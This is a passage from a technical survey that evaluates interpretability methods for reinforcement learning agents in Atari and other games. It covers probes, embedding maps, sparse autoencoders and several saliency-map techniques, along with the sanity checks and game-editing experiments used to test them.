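The map could only suggest what the agent's internal state represented, so they then measured it. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied them to the present, the recent and distant past, and the future, giving 200 facts. For each fact, they trained a probe by logistic regression on 4.5 million game situations. They tested the probes on episodes held back from training. A random split of the frames would have put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

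Each probe is scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random moment when the fact is true above a random moment when it is false. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For the fact that both flags were away from their bases, the score was 91 per cent for the full agent and 70 per cent for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself. The full agent also has a more elaborate memory, which may account for part of the gap. However, Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the probes at several stages of training and found that facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. An untrained memory that happened to retain traces of the past would not explain that order.

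They also found single neurons whose activity closely tracked one fact about the game, including one that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. After about 45,000 training games, this kind of information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games one neuron carried it. This looks like the sort of indicator the Doom experts were searching for by eye, but here the match held over millions of situations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A t-SNE map could easily have missed it, because t-SNE works from the overall distance between states, and a fact carried by one neuron among hundreds may not produce its own cluster.

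Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent "has knowledge" of a fact if a probe can predict the fact from the agent's internal state, which shows only that the fact is encoded. The game screen shows the player's own flag status, so a probe for "Do I have the flag?" may be reading perception rather than memory. Facts about the past are better evidence of memory. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report switching off the teammate neuron to see whether the agent stopped acting on its teammate's possession of the flag.

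### DRLIVE and VISITOR

Later tools linked such maps to the replay, so an analyst could go from a cluster to the moments of play it represents. DRLIVE, the element-sorting tool of Wang and colleagues, is designed for recurrent agents that play Atari games, and it can summarise long episodes. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) report in *VISITOR* that DRLIVE also draws embeddings of different kinds of data, such as screen pixels or the hidden state.

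A cluster in a map of pixels shows only that the screens look alike, not that the network treats them alike. VISITOR, a tool built by Metz and colleagues, places a map of pixels beside a map of hidden states and connects each observation to its activations. If two situations are far apart in the pixel map but mixed together in the hidden-state map, the network may not yet distinguish them. VISITOR uses UMAP instead of t-SNE because Metz and colleagues found that it gave a better balance between local and overall structure. But Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions, including UMAP, misrepresents neighbours for almost all inputs.

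VISITOR also puts states from several agents or training stages on one map. This is harder for activations than for screens, because element 41 in one network does not correspond to element 41 in another that was trained separately. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) avoids this problem by mapping the contents of the Atari console's memory, which has the same format for every agent. Such a map can show which game situations two agents reach, but not how either agent represents them.

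Eight experts tried VISITOR on Atari games, some with a first version and some with an improved one:

| Task | Experts who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Breakout: find critical events, such as the ball breaking through | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout: notice near misses by the paddle | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest: identify refilling oxygen as the critical skill | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest: see that refilling requires collecting divers | 2 of 5 |
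| Ms. Pac-Man: explain why the agents stopped earning reward | 6 of 6 |

How much the map contributed is hard to tell because no comparison group had only the reward curve and the replay, so the success rates apply to the tool as a whole. The experts relied heavily on the reward curve and the game images, and Metz and colleagues report that the map was often underused, "challenging to interpret and sometimes overwhelming". However, two experts first noticed the oxygen refilling from the distinctive pattern it formed on the map.

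### Sparse autoencoders and a hidden rule

A cluster groups whole states, and each state may contain many facts at once. Single elements of an activation vector may not match single facts either, because a network can spread one fact over many elements and use one element for several facts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these facts. Researchers train it on recorded activations to convert each activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, nearly all zero, and then rebuild h from z. Each position in z is a feature. If the method works, a feature is active in one recognisable kind of situation.

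Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this in July 2026 to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) describes the general form of the game: a 6 × 6 board holds pieces of various shapes and colours, and a rule unknown to the player determines which pieces may go into which buckets. Tan and colleagues used nine pieces, four buckets and two possible rules, one of which applied throughout each episode:

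| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent learns only whether the game accepts or rejects each move. Since the two rules differ for every shape, a single move that fits one of them is enough to reveal which applies. An ideal agent would get its first move wrong half the time and make no further mistakes.

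The agent is a transformer, a type of network that carries no hidden state from step to step. At each decision it receives the current board and a record of up to eight earlier moves and their results, so it does not need to store the rejected move, but it must work out each time what the rejection implies. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent tries a move that fits rule 2 and switches to rule 1 if the game rejects it.

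They trained the autoencoder on the agent's activations at the points where it chooses a piece and a bucket, to minimise

loss = ‖rebuilt h − h‖² + β × Σ|zⱼ| + 0.1 × ‖predicted action scores − actual action scores‖².

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by β, keeps most features at zero. The third requires the features to predict the agent's action scores, so training directly favoured features that follow the agent's choices.

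To match features with concepts such as "the agent chose a triangle" or "the agent chose bucket 2", Tan and colleagues calculated each feature's precision, the share of its active moments at which the concept applied. They kept every feature with a precision of at least 0.8, then measured how often at least one of them was active when the concept applied (recall), and how often the concept applied when at least one was active (group precision):

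| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks because the selected features together produce many false alarms. Each feature is right at least 80 per cent of the time when it is active, but different features make their errors at different moments, so the errors add up. When any of a bucket's features is active, the agent has chosen that bucket only about half the time. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, at least one feature for a given bucket is active at roughly half of all decisions. The definition of precision also sets no minimum number of activations, so a feature that was active only five times in 10,000 samples would qualify if it was correct each time.

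The features follow the agent's choice of shape and bucket. In one episode under rule 1, the agent first sent a triangle to bucket 2, and the features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active. After that move was rejected, it sent a triangle to bucket 3, and the features for "triangle" and "bucket 3" were active instead. An observer can infer the rule from such a pair of activations, but also just as well from the list of moves. Tan and colleagues do not report a feature that represents "rule 1" regardless of the shape.

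Two individual features come closer. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This feature might mark the move as a guess, or it might depend on the full board or the lack of earlier moves. The other, number 8720, is active when the agent sends a square to bucket 2, and those moves succeed consistently. That could mean the agent has settled on rule 1. But if the agent always tries rule 2 first, it makes this move only after a rejection has ruled out rule 2, so a feature that represented only the action would have the same success rate. To distinguish a feature for the rule from one for the action, one could look for features that separate the two rules, across all four shapes, after the first result and before the agent has chosen its next piece.

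Tan and colleagues tested none of these features by intervention. They applied the autoencoder to saved activations, so it did not affect the agent's play. If a feature for rule 1 is found, an analyst could switch it off after a rejected first move and watch the next few choices. If the agent uses the feature, it should become less likely to follow rule 1 for every shape, not just the one it tried. Switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength should not have that effect. Researchers have run causal tests of this kind on linear probes in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

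### From one episode to many

Pooling episodes would have helped with several of the Doom readings. The two elements that changed near the health pack could have been given a precision (how often the agent had the pack when they were blue) and a recall (how often they were blue when the agent had the pack). The cases in which the agent missed an item would then have counted as errors with a known frequency, instead of each needing a new explanation.

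Some ambiguities remain even with many episodes. If the agent almost always picks up the health pack as soon as it leaves view, an element that follows either event will score well on both, even over a million steps. To tell which event the element follows, the analyst needs episodes in which one happens without the other, and ordinary play may contain very few of them.

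## Saliency maps of the game screen and what was read from them

Saliency maps are meant to show which part of the screen an agent's action depended on. Embedding maps and autoencoder features describe the state of the network but don't show this. One of the Doom experts relied on a saliency map when he concluded that the agent was intentionally ignoring the soul-sphere. The meaning of a bright or blank patch depends on how the map was calculated, and researchers have used four main kinds of calculation for game agents.

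### Gradients

The simplest method measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Let Q(s, a) be the network's value estimate for action a on screen s. Close to a particular screen s₀, the network behaves almost like a linear function:

Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, with w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀.

The vector w has one entry per pixel, which gives the change in the estimate per unit of extra brightness at that pixel. The analyst draws the sizes of these entries as a heat map, which Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) call a pixel saliency map in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Others call it a Jacobian map, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives. The map takes little computation because a single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel.

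However, the effect of a tiny change can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose an output rises with the brightness of an enemy but levels off once the enemy is half as bright as usual. At full brightness the gradient is zero, even though removing the enemy would greatly lower the output. Gradients can also highlight changes that never occur in the game, such as changes to scattered, unrelated pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) developed their own method because they thought the Jacobian maps in earlier work on game agents were generally poor.

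*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, to build profiles of an agent's attention to each object. The technique passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same.

### Blurring part of the screen

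Perturbation methods alter a region of the screen and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues used a local blur. Their agents received one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at each step and had a recurrent memory. For a frame I and a position (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that peaks at (i, j) and fades with distance. If a pixel has brightness 1 in the original and 0.2 in the blurred copy, and the mask value there is 0.8, its new brightness is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. A blur makes an object's position uncertain without adding the hard edges of a grey or black patch, which the network might treat as a new object.

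The researchers ran the network on both frames and compared the logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into action probabilities. With u for the original logits and u′ for those after blurring, the saliency of the position is

S = ½ ‖u − u′‖² = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)².

Suppose an agent with three actions has logits (2, 0.5, −1), and blurring the area around the ball changes them to (1, 0.5, −0.5). The differences are 1, 0 and −0.5, so the saliency score is S = ½ × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625. The probability of the first action falls from 79 to 55 per cent, so the ball matters to this decision.

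Suppose that blurring some other area adds 1 to every logit, giving (3, 1.5, 0). Then S = ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, more than twice the score of the ball. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the action probabilities don't change. The brightest area on this map would have no effect on what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper, which makes them better pictures but is not evidence that they are more accurate.

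To draw a whole map, they repeated the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 positions per frame, and enlarged the grid to the size of the screen. The network also produces a value estimate, V, so they drew a second map using ½(V − V′)². In their pictures, blue usually marks what affects the action scores and red what affects the value estimate.

A dark area on these maps is hard to interpret. Blurring an empty black part of the screen leaves it black, so its score is zero even if the agent relies on that area being empty. The researchers also blurred only the current frame, so the agent's memory still contained what it had stored from earlier, unblurred frames. If the memory already holds the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball for one frame may make little difference.

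### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues wanted scores for things that people can name. They stored a small picture of each type of object in Ms. Pac-Man and slid it across the screen to find matches. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour, ran the network again and calculated

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a),

where a is the action the agent chose. Unlike the blur score, w has a sign. If the estimate for going right is 10 with a ghost on screen and 14 without it, the ghost scores −4, which makes it a "bad" object. Objects with positive scores are "good".

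A map of objects is much easier to read than one of individual pixels, but the analyst has to decide beforehand what counts as an object, and the network may depend on something the analyst left out, such as the score display. The ghost's score of −4 also doesn't show that the ghost influenced the agent's choice of direction. If removing the ghost would raise the estimates for all four directions by 4, the ghost worsens the agent's prospects without changing which direction it prefers.

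### Attention built into the network

Researchers can apply the methods above to an agent after training. Others build a part into the network that produces a map as the agent plays. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added an attention module between the convolutional layers and the layers that compute the output. The convolutional layers produce a grid in which each cell describes one region of the screen. The module multiplies each cell's features by a positive weight before passing them to the later layers. Training adjusts the module along with the rest of the network. To draw the map, the researchers brighten the region each cell describes in proportion to the cell's weight.

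Agents scored about as well with the module as with the standard network. They averaged 624 points with it and 618 without it in Breakout, and 6,634 with it and 6,949 without it in Beam Rider. A second design gave sharper maps but lower scores.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, used attention as a bottleneck to limit what the agent takes from its view, and wrote that this allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent". That claim seems a little too strong for attention maps in general. A high weight on a region shows that its features reached the later layers, but those layers may not use them. In a design like that of Nikulin and colleagues, a low weight doesn't rule out influence either, because a feature of size 50 with a weight of 0.1 contributes more than a feature of size 2 with a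 weight of 0.9.

Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with recordings of where human players looked, and found a significantly better match than chance. The agent's attention therefore resembles human gaze to some extent, but this does not show that the maps accurately identify what the agent uses. An accurate map for an agent with an unusual strategy should differ from human gaze.

### Separating the chosen action from the rest

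*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tries to solve a problem similar to the example of the ghost that lowers every estimate equally. It illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen takes no part in the tactic, but earlier methods marked it as important for the bishop move because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays.

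Their method, SARFA, has two parts. The first converts the value estimates into relative ones with softmax and measures how far the chosen action â falls when a feature is removed:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) ÷ Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

The second part leaves out the chosen action and applies softmax to the remaining ones, before and after the change. The distance D between these two distributions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the other actions keep their relative standing and grows as it shifts. SARFA then combines the two parts:

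K = 1 ÷ (1 + D), S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp).

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. If we treat the logits in the three-action example as value estimates, blurring the ball gives Δp = 0.24, D = 0.02 and K = 0.98, so S is about 0.38. Adding 1 to every score gives Δp = 0 and S = 0, so SARFA avoids the false alarm that the squared change in logits produced.

The second part is more debatable. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but leaves the value of Stockfish's move unchanged. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant, and SARFA lowers its score. But the pawn is arguably part of the reason Stockfish preferred its move to the other one. Similarly, if an agent goes right because of a ghost on the left, removing the ghost raises the estimate for "left" relative to the other unchosen actions, so D rises and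 the ghost's score falls.

Puri and colleagues list other limitations that apply to most perturbation methods. Removing things can't show the importance of an empty square, and it can create impossible game states, such as Pong without a paddle. Testing one feature at a time also misses combinations. If the agent can choose its action from either of two objects alone, removing just one has no effect, so both look unimportant.

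### What Greydanus and colleagues read from their maps

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that clearly exceeded human scores in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted the strategies that stood out. They also studied agents that played badly, including one for Ms. Pac-Man.

| Game | Reading | Test of the reading |
|---|---|---|
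| Pong | The agent carries out a precise series of moves that works against this opponent | None reported |
| Space Invaders | The agent selects and follows individual targets | None reported |
| Breakout | The agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame | None reported |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The agent follows corridors and does not track ghosts | Researchers checked the reward for being caught, but report no retraining |

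The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The researchers had thought from ordinary replays that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But when the ball approached the agent's paddle, the saliency map highlighted the paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

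That is possible, but an agent that follows the ball closely could produce the same map. Its memory received all the earlier frames unblurred, so it may already have predicted where the ball was going. Greydanus and colleagues say the ball is dark because its movements are deterministic and need little attention in each frame, which fits either account. Saliency maps of ordinary games cannot distinguish the two accounts, but a test in which the ball comes back at an unfamiliar speed or angle could. An agent that relies on a fixed series of moves should miss the ball, while one that predicts its path from memory could adjust.

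After the kill shot, the map centred on the ball. By then neither paddle could affect the outcome, so the highlight can't mean the ball's position was helping the agent win the point. A saliency score measures whether the network's output changes, even if the change makes no difference to the game.

The researchers examined whether the Space Invaders agent fired into dense groups of aliens or targeted single ones. The blue map would highlight a particular alien, the agent would shoot at it, and the red map would then highlight the same alien, apparently in anticipation of the reward. The researchers described this as a sophisticated aiming strategy. However, both maps also tended to highlight the whole area above the ship, and an alien there is likely to be hit whether or not the agent has selected it. A better test would be to count how often the highlighted alien was hit next, compared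 with others equally close to the line of fire.

In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues found that the value map showed little activity at first, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall for 70 frames. They had expected the spot where the agent would dig its tunnel to stand out from early in the game. They described the pattern as a mode that the agent enters and leaves abruptly, with the tunnel location highlighted until the tunnel is finished. Because the highlight was in the value map, it shows that the network's prediction of future reward depended on that part of the wall. It doesn't show that the agent was aiming there, since the prediction could change because the ball had already knocked out several bricks on that side. The highlight may fade partly because a finished tunnel leaves fewer bricks to blur.

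The Ms. Pac-Man reading was the most useful in practice. Several partly trained agents seemed to follow the appearance of the corridors, which changes as Pac-Man eats the dots, instead of Pac-Man's position. The maps highlighted neither Pac-Man nor the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost brought a reward of zero rather than a penalty, which anyone can confirm without the maps. It is less certain that the missing penalty caused the agents to neglect the ghosts, because being caught also deprives an agent of the dots it would have eaten later. Retraining with a penalty would show whether the ghosts then appear in the maps and whether the agent starts to avoid them.

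The researchers gave similar diagnoses for two other weak agents. In Frostbite, the agent's map highlighted the final goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform it should jump to next. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent's map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car. The researchers also drew maps at several stages of training. The Breakout maps were diffuse at first, but later the blue map concentrated on the ball and paddle while the red one highlighted the upper left corner. In Space Invaders, the maps of half-trained agents centred on the shield above the ship, which the researchers took as a sign that these agents were firing upwards without aiming.

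In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later tested readings of this kind by changing the game. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

### Hint pixels with a known answer

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what the saliency map ought to show. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and trained two groups of agents to predict the choices of a strong expert agent. For one group, the brightness of the pixels indicated the expert's most probable action, so these agents could succeed by reading the hints. For the control group, the pixels were random, so the agents had to use the rest of the screen.

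After three million frames of training, all the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps for the agents with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels, and in some frames also the ball.

This is good evidence that the method can detect strong reliance on a small, isolated cue. A method that only highlighted whatever looks interesting to people would probably have missed these pixels. But the cue was unusually easy to detect. It appeared in the same place in every frame, stood apart from the other objects and gave the answer directly, so memory was of no help. In Pong, the paddle and the ball come close together, the agent can predict one frame from the last, and the question is what the agent does not use. The hint-pixel result therefore gives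 little evidence about whether the agent ignores the ball when the saliency map leaves it dark.

The agents also learned by imitation, not by reward, which made it possible to plant a cue with a known role. This is hard to do with agents trained by reward. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to alter, and that it's unclear how an agent that plans for long-term reward should respond to an artificial feature.

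### Maps of networks with random weights

Saliency maps can also be tested without a known answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, starting with the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

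Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network.

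Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness, and their maps of a bird still showed its outline after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. A model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why. The gradient map is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. The multiplied version is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), which is blank wherever the image is black, whatever the weights are.

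Multiplying gradients by pixel brightness can be particularly misleading in Atari games, where a few bright objects move against a mostly black background. In Breakout, the resulting map could highlight only the ball, paddle, bricks and other visible objects, even for an agent that had learned nothing. An analyst might well take this as confirmation that the agent watches the ball.

A method that fails the randomised-weights check can't be used to find out what a network has learned. Passing is a much weaker result, because even a method that coloured pixels at random would pass perfectly if it used the network's weights as the random seed. Any change to the weights would then produce a completely different map. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) also cites Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the check's outcome depends on the data distribution, so the check should not be the only basis for comparing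 methods.

### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues applied the randomised-weights check to game agents and added a test of whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used 1,000 screens from each game. They compared five perturbation methods:

- occlusion, which covers small patches with a single colour
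- the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues
- SARFA
- RISE, which hides many random combinations of regions and averages the results
- LIME, which divides the screen into segments and fits a simple model to predict the output from which segments are visible

When Huber and colleagues randomised the network, most of the maps changed as they should, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious weakness because the output layer determines which action gets the highest score. To find the cause, they altered one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring the change in the chosen action's score, instead of the squared change over all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

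A short calculation suggests why the map looks similar when the output layer's weights are random. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be the weights of the output layer, so that the scores change by WΔh. If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v, and there are m actions, the average value of ‖WΔh‖² is m × v × ‖Δh‖². Because m × v is the same for every position on the screen, a map based on all the actions shows roughly how far the blur moved the hidden layer, and any two random choices of W give much the same map. The trained weights also gave a similar map, which suggests that it too mostly showed how far the hidden layer moved and not which action the movement favoured.

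Greydanus and colleagues used a different training method, so the result may not carry over exactly to their agents, but it is still a reason for caution about the blue maps. In their network, the same memory layer supplies both the action scores and the value estimate, so a blue highlight could partly reflect information used mainly to predict reward.

For the second test, the researchers started from a screen that they had completely blacked out or filled with random noise. They uncovered 84 of its 7,056 pixels at a time, beginning with those that the saliency map ranked highest, and recorded the network's output for the chosen action. If the map has found the right pixels, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured this for the value estimate itself and for the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the general value of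 the situation. A 2021 preprint of the study by Huber and colleagues gives these average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Order of uncovering | Value, black | Advantage, black | Value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
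| Greydanus blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches scored almost six times as high as a random pixel order when the test replaced hidden pixels with black, but lower than a random order when it replaced them with noise. Grey patches reversed the result. Random noise averages out to grey, so each version did well when the test hid pixels in much the same way as the method did. The map ranks pixels by what happens when they turn a particular colour, which is a narrower property than their importance to the agent.

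SARFA did better than occlusion on the advantage but worse on the value estimate. Relatedly, none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at highlighted the score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The displayed score helps the network predict future reward but gives little reason to turn left or right. Someone looking at an occlusion map could easily think the agent was using the score to choose its move.

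The blur method scored close to the random order in most columns. This doesn't contradict the hint-pixel result, because a method can find one overwhelming cue and still rank hundreds of ordinary pixels badly. Huber and colleagues had tuned all five methods on this same type of test, using ten selected screens and keeping only settings that produced a map within three seconds. Even so, no method did well on all four measures. The results also varied greatly from screen to screen. Occlusion with black patches, for example, averaged 3.08, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

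Tuning can't fix one weakness of the test. A screen with a few dozen visible pixels surrounded by black or noise never occurs in the game, and training gives the network no reason to respond to it sensibly. A high score shows that the top-ranked pixels can restore the network's output under these artificial conditions, but not that the agent relies on them in normal play, let alone that an analyst's interpretation of them is correct.

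Researchers who work with image classifiers still face the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results of tests that alter regions of an image depend on the size of those regions, what replaces them and which output the researcher measures. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also reports checks with randomised weights, because a method can score well on such tests even when it is largely independent of the model.

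### A console with known wiring

When there is no correct answer to compare a saliency map with, researchers can check whether different methods agree. Beylier and colleagues repeated their main results with gradient and perturbation methods. Such agreement is reassuring, but methods that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. Beylier and colleagues also used the same set of screens throughout training, so any change in an agent's profile had to come from its weights and not from the size or colour of the objects.

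A more ambitious approach is to build a complex system whose workings are completely known. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software that gradients can pass through. Their versions reproduce the screen exactly in all 64 games they tested. Because they know how every part of the console works, they can check whether a gradient map of it is right.

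In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which a tiny change in the input does not alter, so the ordinary gradient is zero everywhere. A map based on this gradient would be blank, even though the joystick does affect the screen. When Maier and colleagues replaced the whole-number step with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation, the map correctly highlighted only the edges of the cannon.

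Maier and colleagues say that the system is not yet a benchmark, and they have not used it to rank saliency methods or to study a trained agent. They know completely how the joystick affects the picture. But saliency maps of game agents try to explain how a trained network uses the picture to choose joystick movements, and there is still no known correct explanation to check those maps against.

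## Testing a reading by changing the game

Researchers can test an interpretation of a saliency map even without a correct explanation to compare it with. For example, if a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, it should do so wherever the tunnel is in the wall. A researcher who can edit the game can move the tunnel and check whether the agent aims at the new position.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

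Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers that cited one of the main saliency methods for game agents. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps. All 46 relied on interpreting bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included a possible explanation of the behaviour. Only 3 claims came with any further experiment, and none of those 3 was among the 21 based on gradient maps or the 9 based on attention maps.

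Annasamy and Sycara's maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its route. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer worked. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned the role of oxygen, so they watched it play several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

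Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would prove this wrong. They recommend that researchers state their claims in a fixed form:

X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B.

In the Breakout example, X is the bricks, R is the recognition of a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. The behaviour is the most useful part to write down because an experiment can contradict it directly. To put the claim that the agent was ignoring the soul-sphere in this form, the Doom expert would have to name something the agent does.

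### Changing pixels and changing the game

Most saliency methods already alter the screen and measure the effect, so a map might seem to be a test in itself. But blurring the ball doesn't move the ball in the game. It only produces an image that the game would never draw. The alternative is to change the game state, the game's own record of where everything is, and let the game draw the new screen. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

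| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | moving the player to a new position |

A "fat-hand" change alters more than the researcher intended, much as a thick finger can press two keys at once. Whether a change is fat-hand depends on the hypothesis being tested. Moving a tunnel to the left preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball, which matters if the hypothesis is that the agent is aiming.

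The usual Atari emulator offers few ways to edit a game. For their experiments, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), which contains new versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that a researcher can pause at any frame, edit and resume.

### The tunnel that moved

Atrey and colleagues started from a Breakout frame in which the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks. They shifted the whole wall sideways, keeping the tunnel intact, and expected the brightness to move with it. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so they repeated the shift with the ball and paddle moved to the far left. The original pattern did not reappear, either then or when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. They concluded that neither the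 tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle was enough to explain the brightness, which also depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

This is good evidence against the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel and aims at it, but weaker evidence that the saliency map is inaccurate. The prediction that saliency should follow the tunnel assumes that the agent treats tunnels the same way everywhere, which training doesn't require. An agent that always opens the wall in the same place could learn that missing bricks there are valuable and learn nothing about gaps elsewhere. If saliency disappeared when the tunnel moved, the map would then be accurately showing that the agent's policy is tied to one position.

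Telling a bad map from a narrow policy requires seeing where the agent sends the ball. If the agent aims at the moved tunnel while the map stays dark there, the map fails to show something the agent uses. If the agent keeps sending the ball to the tunnel's old location, the map may be right. Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in this experiment.

Tosch and colleagues had measured the behaviour, though in a different agent. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion, and recorded how long the agent took to hit the last brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish them about equally fast on the left and right. Their agent was very quick to clear one central column, and a little slower to clear the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left. The rest took longer, with little difference between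 them. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The researchers also saw the agent hit the ball to predictable places whatever the layout of the bricks.

That fits a policy tied to position. But when Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, the agent coped with most of them, including angles it had probably never met in training, so it had not simply memorised a series of moves. Although it could return these balls, it apparently didn't aim them at unfamiliar gaps.

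Atrey and colleagues trained their agent with A2C, while Tosch and colleagues used PPO. Both are common methods that adjust a policy directly and train a value estimate alongside it. Running the last-brick test on the A2C agent would show whether its dark map was correct.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

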